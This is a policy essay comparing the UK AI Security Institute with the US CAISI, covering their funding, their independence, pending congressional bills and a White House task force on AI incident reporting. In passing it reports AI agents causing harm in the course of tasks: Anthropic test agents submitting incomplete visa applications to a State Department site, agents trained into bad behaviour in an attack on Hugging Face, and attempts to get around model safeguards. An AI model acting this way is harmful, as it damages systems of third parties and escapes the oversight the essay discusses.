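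AISI therefore influenced the prime minister without settling how dangerous AI is. Its letter gave him a careful account of what nobody knew, from people who had tested the models, and he treated that as a reason to act. A cautious official could have read the same letter as a reason to wait. It is hard to know how much the letter changed Burnham's mind, since he had also been discussing AI with the heads of AI companies over the same few days.

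AISI's influence over companies is less clear. Burnham asked them to be transparent and to work with AISI, but did not announce that they would have to. The same day, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier, but the delay could equally have come from Anthropic's own concerns.

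Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies might become less willing to let AISI test their models if it publicly supported strict new laws, but if it stayed silent about a danger that only laws could reduce, it would be failing to give the advice that the public pays for.

Britain is also giving some of the new work to other bodies. The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Budget also included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory. techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give this initiative up to £200 million in model credits and other access. That could be worth more than the government's contribution, and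 researchers who depended on it might find it awkward to criticise either company.

### The American centre in 2026

CAISI does similar work with far less money than AISI. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times.

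The difference probably comes from the $10 million that CAISI is borrowing over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer adds half of this loan to the $10 million from Congress, for a total of $15 million in 2026. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.6 times $10 million. The two comparisons therefore use roughly the same figure for AISI but differ in what they count for CAISI. Neither seems to include the extra £120 million from the October Budget.

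AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as people intend.

They had a difficult year:

- **April:** The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months.
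- **May:** The Department of Commerce took down part of its website describing CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It did not explain why.
- **June:** The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking for the reason.
- **Autumn:** The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump told officials to use "super intelligence" for AI.
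- **November:** The centre still had no permanent director. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was filling in.

CAISI kept testing models throughout this period but had little part in the government's largest decisions about them. The Department of Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and CAISI's leader, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between advisers with access to the president. CAISI also had little part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

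The American government therefore had scientists who had examined the companies' products, and it had legal power over those companies, but it made little use of the scientists when it used that power. If officials would have made the same decision whatever CAISI found, its tests had no value for that decision. They may still have been useful to the companies, or to officials working on other problems.

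Transformer argues that CAISI is weak partly because nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Nobody has a legal duty to listen to AISI either, but it has much more influence, so the lack of legal powers can't be the whole explanation. AISI also has more money and staff, and a prime minister who wants its advice. With only two institutes to compare, nobody can tell which of these advantages matters most. A new prime minister could stop seeking AISI's advice without changing any law.

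Transformer's account calls for some caution because it relies partly on unnamed sources and draws on the ideas of someone employed by Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. The article also reports that CAISI may play a "crucial" part in new voluntary standards for AI models, which would give it more influence than it had in the summer.

### Would reporting to the White House help?

In November 2026, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which gives arguments on both sides.

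Supporters think the arrangement could make the centre more prominent and bring it more money. The decision on Mythos gives them a good argument, because the centre was several steps below the people who made it, in an institute within the Department of Commerce. If the centre's scientists had reported directly to the White House, someone there might at least have asked them about the model's capabilities before deciding.

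Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh, who helped write the Federation of American Scientists' plan for an evaluation clearinghouse, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. The administration had already removed a director and stopped publication while the centre was formally at a distance from the White House, so that distance gave it little protection. But a scientist who reports directly to the president's staff may feel more pressure to soften a warning before writing it down, which Congress would find harder to detect than a missing report.

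AISI is also close to the head of government and still publishes research, which suggests that an institute can have access to political leaders without becoming secretive. However, Burnham agreed with the letter he asked AISI to publish, and it helped him argue for his G20 plan. It would be a harder test of AISI's independence if it found that a model the prime minister had promoted was dangerous.

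A fixed deadline for publishing an institute's findings makes it easier for the public to check for interference. Suppose the American centre tested a model in June and had to publish its results within 60 days, except for details that could help an attacker. The White House could read the results first and argue against them, but if August ended without a report, the public would know that something had gone wrong. This duty would bind the government without placing new restrictions on companies.

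### What Congress could change

Several proposals would change who gathers evidence about AI in the United States, and what they can require.

| Proposal | What it would add | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | A basis in law for CAISI, and $20 million a year | A House committee approved it in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits of developers and transparency reports | Two House members introduced it in July, and one is rewriting it |
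| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board to investigate serious incidents | Two House members introduced it on 18 November |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice to the president, possibly including a duty to report incidents | Its report is due around 1 February 2027 |

The present Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

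H.R. 9363, a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would change how CAISI works the least. It would establish the centre in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously. On 30 November the centre was still called CAISSI and had about $10 million a year, so the bill had not taken effect.

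Obernolte himself calls $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know how much the centre would need (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, he also withdrew it because a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the centre could use more resources, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. The larger sum may therefore have a better chance in the new Congress.

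Even $20 million is less than a quarter of AISI's annual funding before its recent increase. With $100 million, the centre could hire more people and repeat its tests more often, but the White House could still ignore the results. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, though Congress could still stop funding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it from the Department of Commerce to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth.

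The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go much further. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST, while keeping it in the Department of Commerce. The centre would license private organisations to audit AI models. Each leading developer would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

Under this plan, the centre would become partly a regulator, since it could refuse auditors permission to work, though it would have no such power over the models. The audit requirement would be an evidence-seeking policy, because developers would have to let an auditor look but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. It would solve the problem that METR faced at OpenAI only if the law also specified what auditors could see. Otherwise, developers could choose which records to show and would still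 control most of the evidence.

The centre might also find it hard to combine licensing auditors with doing research. If its scientists discovered a serious fault that a licensed auditor had missed, they would be exposing a mistake by an organisation their colleagues had approved. Congress could reduce the problem by giving licensing and research to separate offices.

Most Democrats opposed the draft because it would also have overridden many state laws on AI. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its main provisions on advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong. The bill proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and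 colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a body closer to the National Transportation Safety Board. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, want a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its findings would not make anyone legally liable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

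The proposed board would be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal computer networks. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA ordered civilian agencies in June to fix software flaws in order of risk. If attackers broke in through a flaw that CISA had treated as a low priority, the board would have to criticise its own parent agency. A majority of its members would also have to approve each investigation, so the board could decline one that might embarrass the government. The bill would require the board to publish its criteria for choosing cases, which would make such a refusal easier to challenge.

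Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, has proposed an independent five-member board instead. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes it as a non-regulatory body that could subpoena evidence. It would have to publish its findings, and companies could report near misses to it anonymously. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the board could ask how training had produced the agents' behaviour even if the developer did not want to discuss it, but it could not make the developer train its models differently.

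Like the National Transportation Safety Board, either board would usually start work only after something had gone wrong. The United States could therefore create a good investigation board and still need CAISI to test models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration is considering a reporting duty of its own. On 4 October 2026 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send him recommendations. According to MeriTalk, Clayton wants companies to have a quick and thorough way to report incidents, and the group is considering whether to make reporting mandatory.

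Clayton cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August 2026. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems. An incomplete application does little harm, but the same fault in a more capable agent, or on a more important website, could do much more. Officials who hear promptly about small failures have a better chance of finding the cause before it leads to a more harmful one.

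Hindustan Times reports that the group's charter also covers whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The review will include the possible harm from excessive regulation. Trahan objected that the group has no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority. This is a fair objection to relying on the group alone, since the next president could drop its recommendations, but the group could still persuade Congress to act.

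In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement that Trump called "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reports. A duty to report incidents would help if officials knew what to do with the reports. They would need staff who could tell a harmless fault from an early sign of something worse, and CAISI already employs some. But if the reports stayed inside the White House, researchers elsewhere would learn nothing more about these failures.
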